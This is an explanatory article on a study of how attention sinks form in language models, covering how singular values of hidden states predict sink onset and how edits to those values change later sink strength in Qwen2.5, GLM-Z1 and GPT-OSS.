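Good studies often use a log to find a pattern and then an intervention to test it. Yang and Song (2026) did this for attention sinks in *Before Attention Sinks Form*. They asked whether the hidden states change before the first token becomes a sink. They define the sink's starting point as the first layer where, in at least half of the attention heads, later positions give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average.

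Sinks tend to form at a typical layer in each model, so a predictor could succeed just by identifying the layer. Yang and Song therefore compared prompts only within the same model and at the same layer, before a sink had formed. They described each prompt's states by their singular values, which, much like matrix entropy, measure how widely the tokens spread over different directions. They kept all data from a prompt on the same side of each split and resampled whole prompts to calculate uncertainty.

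Predictions were scored by average precision, which is 1 when all positive cases are ranked first. Using current attention alone to predict whether a sink would form at the next layer gave 0.857. Adding the singular values raised the score to 0.913, and the 95% interval for the gain was 0.028 to 0.087. In a stricter test that ranked prompts only against others at the same layer of the same model, the gain was 0.107 for sinks forming within two layers, 0.053 within three, and near zero within four.

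These results depend on the prompts. A larger test on Qwen3 included 372 prompts that the researchers had not used in an earlier check. On those prompts, the gain was 0.102, but its interval included zero. With texts of 256 tokens, 499 of 500 prompts formed a sink at the same layer of Qwen3, so there was almost no variation to predict.

The log was enough to rule out massive activations as the reason some attention sinks formed earlier than others. Across 50 Qwen3 prompts, the sink formed at layer 3 in 10 prompts and at layer 7 in the other 40, but the massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups.

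To test whether the singular values matter, Yang and Song edited them after a layer had computed its attention and before the next layer began. Suppose the singular values are 3 and 1, so the two directions account for 90% and 10% of the sum of squares. Lowering the first value and raising the second by the same factor, then rescaling to preserve that sum, might give 2.34 and 2.12, or shares of 55% and 45%. The edit leaves the average state and the directions unchanged. Yang and Song learned which values to raise or lower from natural differences between prompts, and compared each edit with random edits that changed the states by the same amount.

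The table shows the difference in later sink strength between pushing the singular values in the learned direction and pushing them in the opposite one:

| Model | Difference in sink strength | p-value against random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | −0.008 | 0.031 |
| GLM-Z1 | −0.015 | 0.031 |
| GPT-OSS | +0.056 | 0.046 |

For example, a p-value of 0.031 would result if 1 of 64 random edits did at least as well as the learned one. That is moderate evidence, and the first two effects are small. The GPT-OSS result is the strongest because the researchers fixed the layer, the edit and the outcome in advance, then found the effect in all 30 new prompts.

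In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, making the singular values more like those of prompts in which a sink is about to form weakened the later sink. Someone who had seen only the log would probably have predicted the opposite. The experiment shows that later attention depends on the singular values, but it does not show that the change preceding a natural sink causes it.

Yang and Song acknowledge that their edits may create states the model never reaches by itself. They limited the size of the edits and checked how much the output changed, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. A baseline log from the same layer would show how many of the edited singular values fall outside the natural range.
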